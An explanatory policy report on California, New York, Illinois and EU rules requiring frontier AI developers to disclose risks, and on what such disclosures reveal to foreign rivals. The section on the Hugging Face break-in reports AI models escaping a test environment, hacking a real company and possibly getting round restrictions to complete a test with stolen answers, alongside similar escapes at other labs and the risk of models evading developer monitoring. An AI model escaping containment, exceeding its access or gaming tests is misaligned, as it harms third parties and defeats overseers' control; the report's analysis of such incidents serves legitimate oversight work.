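# AI transparency laws and what they tell foreign rivals

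## The laws, the rivals and the question

AI transparency laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to describe the models' dangers and how they guard against them. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have such laws. Companies must publish some of these documents and send others in confidence to a government office. Anyone can read the published documents, including officials and engineers in a country that competes with the developer's own for the lead in AI. In most writing on the subject that country is China, and "rival" can mean either a competing country or a company based there.

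The laws also cover models that are not on sale. Developers often use a new model internally for months before customers see it, and some models may never go on sale. Outsiders know least about these models, so a rival can learn more from a document about one of them than from a document about a chatbot it can test.

### Frontier models

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term general-purpose AI for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as generating text, images or audio. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls the strongest of these frontier models. Its examples from March 2025 included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, from China, DeepSeek's R1.

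A company needs to be able to check in advance whether a law applies to it, but nobody can measure what a model can do before it exists. California's legislature therefore based its threshold on the computation used in training. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial archive copy of the law, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the further rounds of training that developers apply to a base model. Most of the duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's.

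Computing power is a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) noted in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that only a few models had crossed California's computing threshold by October 2025, though they expected the other major laboratories to follow soon. DeepSeek's latest models fell below the threshold, even though US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. At that point, a Chinese reader would have learned about American models from the documents published under California's law, but there would have been no matching document about DeepSeek's. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

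### Why the best models stay inside

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment, or internal use, as making a system available only within the organization that built it. The boundary is less clear in practice, because a company's staff and its customers may use the same model for very different work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes any model that does privileged work inside a laboratory, such as writing training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if outsiders can use it too.

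Safety testing accounts for some of the delay before release. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4. Companies may also keep models internal for longer for commercial reasons. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that half of the 20 interview participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected a public release. One participant described a company that trains a large model but never sells it, because it costs too much to run and because competitors could distil it by training their own models on its answers. The company instead distils the model itself and sells the cheaper copies. Twenty people's expectations are weak evidence of what companies will do, and some participants thought the answer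 would vary by company. But the reasoning fits the incentives that Kwon and Casper describe, since a model that automates scarce expertise may be worth more to its owner as a private advantage than as a product.

Kwon and Casper point out that developers often use "helpful-only" versions of their models internally, which comply with any request. These models may also read private code, change experimental code and launch training runs, which a customer's chatbot cannot do.

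Much of this work goes into building the next model. By January 2026, when Kwon and Casper wrote, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had set a goal of "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model widely inside the company during the later stages of the model's development, and reported that staff who worked with it became four times as productive on average. Bengio and colleagues treat the effect of such work on future progress as a large unknown. They say progress to 2030 could slow, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

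An observer who judges a laboratory by its products may therefore be judging older work. The safety problem also arises from models that laboratories keep internal. Charnock and colleagues warn that a faulty or compromised internal model could plant exploitable flaws in code or poison its successor's training data. Customers, independent researchers and journalists find many of the faults in released products, but they have no access to internal models. Kwon and Casper add that regulators cannot reliably find out which internal systems exist, let alone what they can do.

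### What the laws are for

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed broader rules on AI development, and asked leading academics for advice on what to do instead. They wrote the California Report, and the legislature cited its principles when it passed the transparency law a year later.

Bommasani and colleagues call transparency an "instrumental, rather than terminal, goal" that serves accountability. They think disclosure often falls short of that purpose unless somebody can verify it, hence their motto of "trust but verify". Their historical warnings come from tobacco and oil, where companies held research on the harm their products did that the public and policymakers lacked. For AI, they cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 large developers on how much they made public. Average scores were 34% for training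 data, 31% for measures against risk and 15% for the effects of models once in use.

Bommasani and colleagues say government can use the information to buy AI sensibly, design policy, and direct scarce enforcement staff to the right cases. All three uses would work if companies reported only to officials. The argument for publishing is that citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to notice harm from a technology, so Bommasani and colleagues conclude that policy should often put the public first, though a government agency or a certified auditor is sometimes the right recipient.

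The laws that followed differ in their duties but share this aim:

- **California.** Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It makes large developers publish a frontier AI framework, the document in which a company explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and send the state confidential summaries of the risk from internal use. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) dates its start to January 2026.
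- **New York.** The RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 with similar duties. Large developers must also register with a state office by that day, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported.
- **Illinois.** Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, described it as modelled on the California and New York bills. It starts in 2027.
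- **European Union.** The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, alongside a code of practice that spells out how to meet them. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers a year later. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

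Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025, when most such commitments were voluntary. Some of what the laws now require companies to disclose was therefore already public, and a fair estimate of what rivals learn from the laws has to exclude it.

### Three audiences

A company can disclose to the public, to a regulator at home or to a regulator abroad. California's law uses the first two. A company publishes its framework on its website and sends its internal-use summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must restrict the summary to staff with a specific need to know. The law also exempts the summary from public-records requests.

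The EU AI Office is a foreign regulator that can demand technical documents from American AI developers, but it isn't a rival in the sense used here because it answers to an allied bloc. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

Foreign rivals can read a published report directly, but they can get a confidential one only through theft, a leak or careless sharing. That risk depends partly on how many offices hold a copy, and the number may grow. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports over a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

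Without a working confidential channel, regulators and foreign rivals learn about AI incidents from the same public disclosures. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article on EU enforcement in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, reports a complaint by Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. Readers in Beijing could find out the same way. The AI Office's enforcement powers began only that August, so the case is little evidence of how well the new system works, but it does show that a regulator without such a system has to rely on what companies publish.

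### Two kinds of gain

Charnock and colleagues describe several ways a disclosure may help a rival catch up. A breakdown of computing power can reveal a laboratory's research strategy, an account of how staff use a model can point competitors to uses they had not thought of, and details about how a model relates to others can reveal a new training run long before release. A description of safeguards carries a different danger, since a thief or saboteur can study it for weak points. Companies can usually publish their methods for shaping a model's behaviour without exposing a weakness, but they often cannot safely describe the monitors and filters that catch violations.

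A disclosure may also give a rival a better estimate of the leader's progress. Anthropic's fourfold productivity figure, for example, contains no method that anyone could copy, but it suggests that the company's research may be speeding up. A rival government that believes this may act on it.

The two gains can call for different limits. Cutting technical detail protects a method but not an estimate, because the sensitive part of an estimate is the headline number. Delaying publication does more to protect an estimate, which goes stale within months, than a useful technique, which stays useful until the field moves past it. Charnock and colleagues suggest summarizing details of strategy and workflow at a high level. Where a figure on computing power might push competitors to race, they would withhold it from the public and give it to regulators, or to outside evaluators under a non-disclosure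 agreement.

The California Report deals mainly with the risk of helping others catch up. Bommasani and colleagues would publish what competitors already know, give sensitive commercial information to a government that can protect it, and handle specific vulnerabilities with care. They also argue that the industry is so opaque that it could reveal more with little or no harm to security or trade secrets. This is persuasive for methods, since the public doesn't need to know them to judge the risk. It is less persuasive for estimates of how capable a company's internal models are and how much they speed up its research. A legislature would most need those estimates before acting, but they are also what a rival would most like to find out, so no edited version could fully inform the legislature without also helping the rival.

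### The question

Transparency can do harm if a published document helps a foreign rival reach the AI frontier sooner or alarms its government into hurrying. But the document might also calm a government that had imagined something worse.

Secrecy also keeps information from lawmakers at home. A foreign intelligence service can recruit a company's employees and break into its networks, while state legislators rely on what companies tell them. If a laboratory guards its secrets badly, withholding a document from the public may keep it from almost everyone except the rival, leaving legislators to write rules for a technology that foreign officials understand better than they do. How often this happens is unknown, because services that succeed have good reason to hide it. The case for secrecy is strongest where a company's security is good, which outsiders can seldom judge.

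Withholding information can also weaken security. David Rein of METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic had to give only one outsider access and didn't have to publish anything. Each piece of information can therefore be published, withheld or shared with a limited audience. The choice depends on who at home needs the information, which of the two gains a rival would get from it, and whether a narrower audience could put it to the same use.

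## What the state laws in California, New York and Illinois make developers reveal

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish how they manage risk in general and what they found when they assessed the models they have released. They must also report their findings about models that only their own staff use, but these go to a state office in confidence. New York and Illinois have adopted the same division between public and confidential disclosure.

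All three laws deal with catastrophic risk, which has a narrow meaning. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition doesn't mention the speed of a company's own research, so a developer has to assess and report how much its internal models accelerate that research only if its own framework treats acceleration as a source of catastrophic risk.

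### The published framework

SB 53 lists ten topics that a large developer's frontier AI framework must cover, and three of them concern models that outsiders can't use:

- Item 4 is how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or to use it "extensively internally".
- Item 7 is how the company protects the weights of unreleased models, the numbers that a thief would need to run a copy, from its own staff as well as from outsiders.
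- Item 10 is how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round the oversight meant to control it.

These items require companies to describe their methods. A company can satisfy item 10 by explaining which tests it runs on internal models and who reviews the results, without naming a model or giving a score. The legislature left "extensively" undefined, so each company decides how much internal use should prompt a review.

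*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff published by METR, points out that the commitments a company makes in its framework are legally binding. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But a company that writes its own rules has a reason to write them loosely, because a precise promise is easier to break. For a foreign reader, legal force makes a framework more reliable than an ordinary corporate statement, though it may also make it less specific.

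A company must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, which could reveal more than the framework itself. For example, a company may add a new threshold for dangerous capabilities because an unreleased model is getting close to it, and a careful reader could infer this months before the model's release.

### The report at release

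A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. For smaller developers, the report is mostly basic information, such as the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement.

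SB 53 ties the deadline to deployment, which it defines as letting a third party use, modify or copy a model, or combine it with other software. Use by the company's own staff doesn't count, and neither does giving outsiders the model mainly so they can help develop or evaluate it. A company could therefore use a model internally for a year, and have outside testers examine it, before it had to publish a report. A limited release to a few customers would count as deployment. The company also has some say over when a modified version requires a report, because it explains in its framework how it decides whether a change is substantial.

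Some findings from the period when a model is used only internally should become public when the company releases it. The company's transparency report must summarize the risk assessments it made of the model under its framework, and the framework has to cover internal use. On that reading, the law delays publication of those findings. If the company never releases the model, it does not have to publish the report.

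### The internal-use summary

While a large developer keeps a model in-house, the main source of information about it is the summary that the company sends to California's Office of Emergency Services. The summary covers "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" and is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company specifies in writing.

An earlier version of California's bill required developers to publish risk assessments of models they use internally. An amendment replaced this requirement with confidential summaries, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The California Legislature explained in the act that publishing such assessments could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. It did not mention foreign competitors there, although the act allows companies to redact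 published documents on national-security grounds.

SB 53 lets the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but this permission does not cover summaries of internal-use assessments. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, find this confusing, because assessments of internal models are perhaps the most likely source of information that bears on national security. The omission also weakens the case for collecting the summaries, because if they are supposed to help legislators write better laws, legislators should be able to see them.

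SB 53 requires a summary of whatever assessments the company has made but sets no minimum for what an assessment must include. Arnold and Llerena warn that under such a rule a company has an incentive to assess less, or less rigorously. Item 10 of the framework is a partial check, since the company must describe how it assesses internal risk and then do what it described. But the company decides what that description says. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that companies will file every quarter even when nothing has changed and the reports will become a formality. Outsiders can't tell whether either is happening, because the summaries are confidential.

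### Incidents, false statements and fines

A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report includes the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. These reports are exempt from public-records requests.

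From January 2027 the Office must also send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, with details aggregated and names removed. Few companies are large enough to fall under the law, so readers who follow the industry may be able to guess which company a passage is about.

SB 53 also forbids a developer to say anything materially false or misleading about the catastrophic risks that its frontier models pose or the way it manages them. Large developers may not mislead anyone about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The ban should also cover interviews and blog posts, because it isn't limited to the documents that the law requires. A company can stay silent about an internal model, but it breaks the law if it publicly denies a catastrophic risk that it knows the model poses.

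Only the Attorney General can sue over a violation, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. An earlier version allowed $10 million, according to the Assembly committee. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for counting as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of that. The penalty applies only to large developers, so smaller frontier developers have duties under the act but don't face this fine.

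### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The RAISE Act and Illinois's law follow California's closely, often word for word. Dunne (2026) interprets the three laws as intentionally coordinated, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that they amount to a national standard in practice, because developers operate in all three states.

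| Duty | Who reads it | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 | Illinois, from 1 January 2027 | Treatment of internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Anyone | In force; yearly review | Same, but "in detail" | From 1 January 2028 | Describes general methods |
| Transparency report | Anyone | At or before release | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries | Not due while a model stays internal |
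| Internal-use summary | State office, in confidence | Every three months, or on the company's own reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts | Its whole subject |
| Incident report | State office, in confidence; in Illinois also the Attorney General | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in danger | Form records whether internal use was involved |
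| Registration | State office, which publishes a list of developers | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year | Applies once training begins |
| Independent audit | Anyone, after redaction | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 | Checks that the company follows its own procedures |

The 24-hour notice goes to the police or another suitable authority in all three states. New York and Illinois set maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

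Lawyers disagree about how much more New York requires companies to publish than California does. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* calls the two states' frameworks and transparency reports identical. Kodama and Chen think New York requires a more detailed framework, and the wording supports them. California makes a company describe how it "approaches" each of the ten topics, while the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) makes it describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The effect depends on how strictly the new office in New York's Department of Financial Services reads that wording. If it reads it strictly, companies that publish one framework for every state will give readers everywhere the more detailed version New York requires.

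New York also lets more officials see the confidential files. Its office may pass internal-use summaries as well as incident reports to other government bodies at its discretion. This fixes the gap Arnold and Llerena found in California's law but creates more copies to protect.

Registration may give rivals a little new information. The laws count a company as a frontier developer once it has started training a model that it intends to take past the computing threshold. If its revenue also makes it a large developer, it must register before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York or Illinois, and each state will publish a list of registered companies. Rivals would learn nothing new from seeing OpenAI on a list, but the name of a large company with no known frontier model would suggest that it has begun to train one.

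Illinois's audits are the biggest addition to the public record. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check their compliance with the duties on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises without copying them. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail and describe any material departures from the law. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and the report itself, with appropriate redactions. Readers could then learn from an outside source whether the developer follows its own procedures for internal models, but they would learn much less about what those models can do, because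 the audit covers compliance.

Other states may adopt similar laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and cites examples including bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities with some safeguards switched off. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its part five days later. Only California's law was in force at the time, but all three states define a critical safety incident identically, so New York and Illinois would classify a similar breach the same way from 2027.

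Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm: unauthorized access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, and a loss of control that causes death or injury. The break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so none of these three applies.

The remaining category covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena take these conditions in turn:

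- The models may have deceived OpenAI by getting round its restrictions and using stolen answers to complete the test. They may also simply have used every means available, and the public accounts in July did not establish whether they had tried to hide it.
- The break-in happened during an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed that evaluation to measure hacking in a closed environment. It had not planned for an attack on a real company, so this condition is arguably met.
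- The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to satisfy, because an event with no injuries and little damage is a long way from mass death or a billion-dollar loss.

They conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. The last condition makes the case closer than they suggest. Autonomous cyberattacks and evading a developer's control are two of the three kinds of conduct in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, and the models did both. The condition requires evidence of increased risk, which can exist without a catastrophe. But the law sets no baseline for measuring an increase, and the company makes the first judgement about its own incident. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, reported without qualification that the incident fell outside the rules, as did similar escapes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed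 days later.

A mandatory report would have added little, because a company could complete the state's form with less information than OpenAI volunteered to the public. The form includes none of the questions that Arnold and Llerena list as important for judging the event, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, how OpenAI detected the breach and how long it took to respond.

Other parts of SB 53 may still apply. If OpenAI assessed the catastrophic risk from internal use after the break-in, it had to send the state a summary, though the law doesn't define "internal use" and a test may not count. If OpenAI had broken a commitment in its framework, the Attorney General could seek a fine. Constantin also reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules because of the incident. If that materially changed the framework, OpenAI would have to publish the change and its reasons within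 30 days, so it might have to explain publicly what it learned even if the law didn't require it to report the incident.

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI has separate duties to the EU after the same event.

### Proposals to strengthen SB 53

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen it. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major laboratory to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wants SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents, which it defines as conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that models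 can't bypass a company's internal controls.

That definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in as well as attempts that fail, since the conduct only has to be capable of causing harm. It would not cover a model that deceives its own developer without touching anyone else's systems. The state would learn what monitoring found only if developers also had to report it.

Arnold and Llerena would go further and have developers report events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced biological or cyber abilities, or that expose a failure of safety or security, even if no one has been harmed. Most of these reports could follow a relaxed schedule and stay confidential, so the state could learn more without revealing more to rivals. But Arnold and Llerena also value public debate, and note that much of the useful analysis of the Hugging Face incident came from people outside government working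 from public facts. The state would lose that help if all incident reports were confidential.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), also finds the incident rules inadequate. It says California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It treats other basic choices as open, including which companies the law should cover, how officials should sort incident reports, and how detailed frameworks should be. The level of detail will largely determine how much rivals can learn from the frameworks.

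New York may be the first to settle how much detail developers must disclose. Its office can add reporting or publication requirements by regulation, while SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services make rules only about which federal reporting standards can stand in for the state's own.

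## What the European Union's rules make developers reveal

The European Union collects much more detail about AI models than the American states do, but it makes companies publish less. Most of the detail goes in confidence to the EU AI Office, so American developers have to describe their models, safeguards and research plans to an allied but foreign regulator. How much the Office learns about models that never go on sale depends on how lawyers interpret a few lines of the AI Act.

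### From the AI Act to the code of practice

The AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to keep technical documentation, among other duties. For models with "systemic risk", Article 55 also requires companies to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Systemic risk is the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives chemical and biological incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks as examples. The Act presumes that any model above its computing threshold carries systemic risk.

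Article 55 doesn't specify how much testing is enough or what a report should contain. Independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to fill in that detail, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. The Commission accepts the code as an adequate way to show compliance, and a company that doesn't sign must show it some other way. According to the code's safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

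The drafting chairs expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission's page on the code, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. The Act still applies to them if they offer models in the EU, but they haven't promised to send the AI Office the documents that signatories send. The Office therefore regularly receives information about most leading American models, but may have to ask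 for the same information about Chinese ones.

### Enforcement since August 2026

According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Office can first demand information under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, bring in independent experts and request access to the source code. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, far above California's maximum. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web that the Office can fine a company simply for refusing a request or giving a misleading answer, and that being based in the United States offers no protection. According to the law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), models that were on the market before August 2025 have a transition period.

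The Office used the first of these powers within weeks. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients of information requests in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission didn't name them. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after the Office judged the documents they had volunteered about their summer hacking incidents insufficient.

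The Office still has a small staff for this work. Fortune (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people, while the chairs of the code had wanted its safety unit alone to grow to 100.

### The framework and the model report

Signatories must give the AI Office three kinds of document and may have to publish a fourth. Each kind has different rules on what a company can leave out.

| Document | Who reads it | When it is due | What the company may leave out |
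|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | AI Office | Within five business days of the company's final approval | Nothing |
| Model report | AI Office | By the time the model goes on the market, then at least every six months for the company's most capable models, with some exceptions | Passages that national security laws binding on the company require it to remove |
| Serious-incident report | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Two to 15 days after the company learns that its model was involved | Passages it must remove to comply with other EU law |
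| Summaries of the framework and model report | Anyone | No fixed deadline | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |

The framework resembles the one that California requires, but it must also contain a forecast. Signatories define tiers of dangerous capability for each risk, and at least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. They estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the company must explain its assumptions. Rivals would find such a forecast very useful. The code counts the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk, so a framework could contain a company's estimate of when its models will be able to do that.

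The model report is longer, and three of its parts matter most here:

- **How the company uses the model.** Measure 7.1 requires a general account of the model's design and training, and of how the company has used it and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.
- **Test results and plans.** Measure 7.3 requires all evaluation results that help explain the model's systemic risks, with at least five random samples from each relevant test. The company must also describe every safeguard and security measure, the techniques it intends to use to develop the model over the next six months, and how its more advanced models may differ.
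- **Advances that change the risks.** Measure 7.5 covers anything about the model that materially changes the risk landscape. The examples include scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve models, more efficient architectures, and techniques that make it easier to train one model across scattered data centres.

A rival could use the model report to copy methods and to judge how far ahead the company is. The code asks only for summaries or high-level descriptions of the most sensitive items, so a company has some control over how much it gives away. But the report on a released model may still describe a successor that the company is using internally.

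The company can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the Office believes the company is acting in good faith. In that case, it must immediately send an interim version with its reasons for considering the risk acceptable and any information under Measure 7.5. The Office would therefore receive the account of new research methods before the test results.

### What the public sees

Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. California's duty to publish has no such condition. The code doesn't specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so the company decides unless the AI Office objects.

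A published summary of a model report must describe the safeguards and the risk assessment's results at a high level. Companies do not have to publish a summary for a model that meets the code's criteria for being "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. If all of a company's models meet those criteria, it does not have to publish a summary of its framework either.

The measure doesn't mention national security as a reason to withhold information, but the exception for sensitive commercial information would cover much of the same material. A company could use this exception to remove its capability forecast, its plans for the next six months or a new training method. The measure doesn't require companies to publish incident reports. For companies that already publish under California's law, the European measure probably adds little that a foreign reader could use.

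### Does the Act cover a model that never goes on sale?

California's law explicitly mentions internal use. The AI Act doesn't, and Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls its coverage of internal use an open question. The Act distinguishes models from systems, which combine one or more models with the software, tools and permissions that let them act. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service there, and "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the company's own use. For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing on the market, which sounds like selling. On a plain reading, the Act could therefore cover an internal system but not the model inside it, even though the systemic-risk duties apply to the model.

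Pistillo offers two ways around this problem. One is to read "placing on the market" broadly. The Act defines the phrase as the first supply for use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge, and other EU laws treat use in a company's own business as commercial. The Commission's guidelines also list use for "internal processes" as an example of placing a general-purpose model on the market. But Pistillo doubts that this reading fits the natural meaning of the words, and the reading would remove most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

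Pistillo finds the other route more persuasive. It relies on Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which treats a model as placed on the market when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service. A model needs tools, computing power and access to code before it can do much work inside a laboratory, so most models in serious internal use would qualify. Otherwise the Act might apply to weak models in internal tools but not to the strongest ones.

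The same recital contains an exception that may defeat much of this argument. The duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others, provided the use doesn't affect people's rights. Pistillo mentions this only in a footnote. A model that writes most of a company's code is arguably essential to its products, while one that runs exploratory experiments may not be. Recitals also guide how courts interpret a law's articles but cannot override them, so a court could still hold that Article 2(1)(a) excludes internal models.

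The Act also covers people who use AI systems in the EU and systems abroad whose output someone uses there (Articles 2(1)(b) and 2(1)(c)). An American laboratory's internal system might therefore be covered if engineers in Dublin could log in to it or work with its results. If the laboratory kept the system and its output away from European staff, it would have a good argument that the Act didn't apply.

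Two further provisions exempt research. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. If this covered all AI research, the internal models of most concern would be exempt. Pistillo argues that the exclusion is narrow, because Recital 25 separates scientific research from research aimed at products. Pistillo draws the line by analogy with the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes controlled laboratory experiments on less than a tonne of a substance a year from work to develop or scale up a product. On this analogy, training a model with a deliberate flaw to study the flaw would be scientific research, while finding ways to use chips more efficiently would be product development.

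This depends on the choice of analogy. The EU's data protection law interprets scientific research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work, and laboratories could claim far more of their work as research under that definition. Pistillo acknowledges that some pure science is done on an enormous scale, such as at the Large Hadron Collider, and that research without a product in mind may still shape the next generation of models.

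Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Pistillo reads the exemption as ending when internal deployment begins. That point is hard to identify in practice. For example, Anthropic gave staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional use while it was still training the model.

Kwon and Casper accept the argument from Recital 97 but conclude that the AI Office would still learn little about a purely internal model. They expect the Office to receive only the general framework and any incident reports, because model reports are due when a model is placed on the market. This is hard to reconcile with the Recital 97 argument. If an internal model counts as placed on the market under the recital, the company should owe a model report by the time staff start using it. If it doesn't, the Act's duties may not apply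 to the model at all.

Their other criticisms apply under either reading. The company decides whether a change is big enough to require an updated report, so a model that improves through many small steps might never trigger one. The Office can demand documents about an internal model only if it knows the model exists.

### Serious incidents and OpenAI's July report

Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code turns this into deadlines, which run from the time the company learns of its model's involvement:

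- Two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of a model's weights.
- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.
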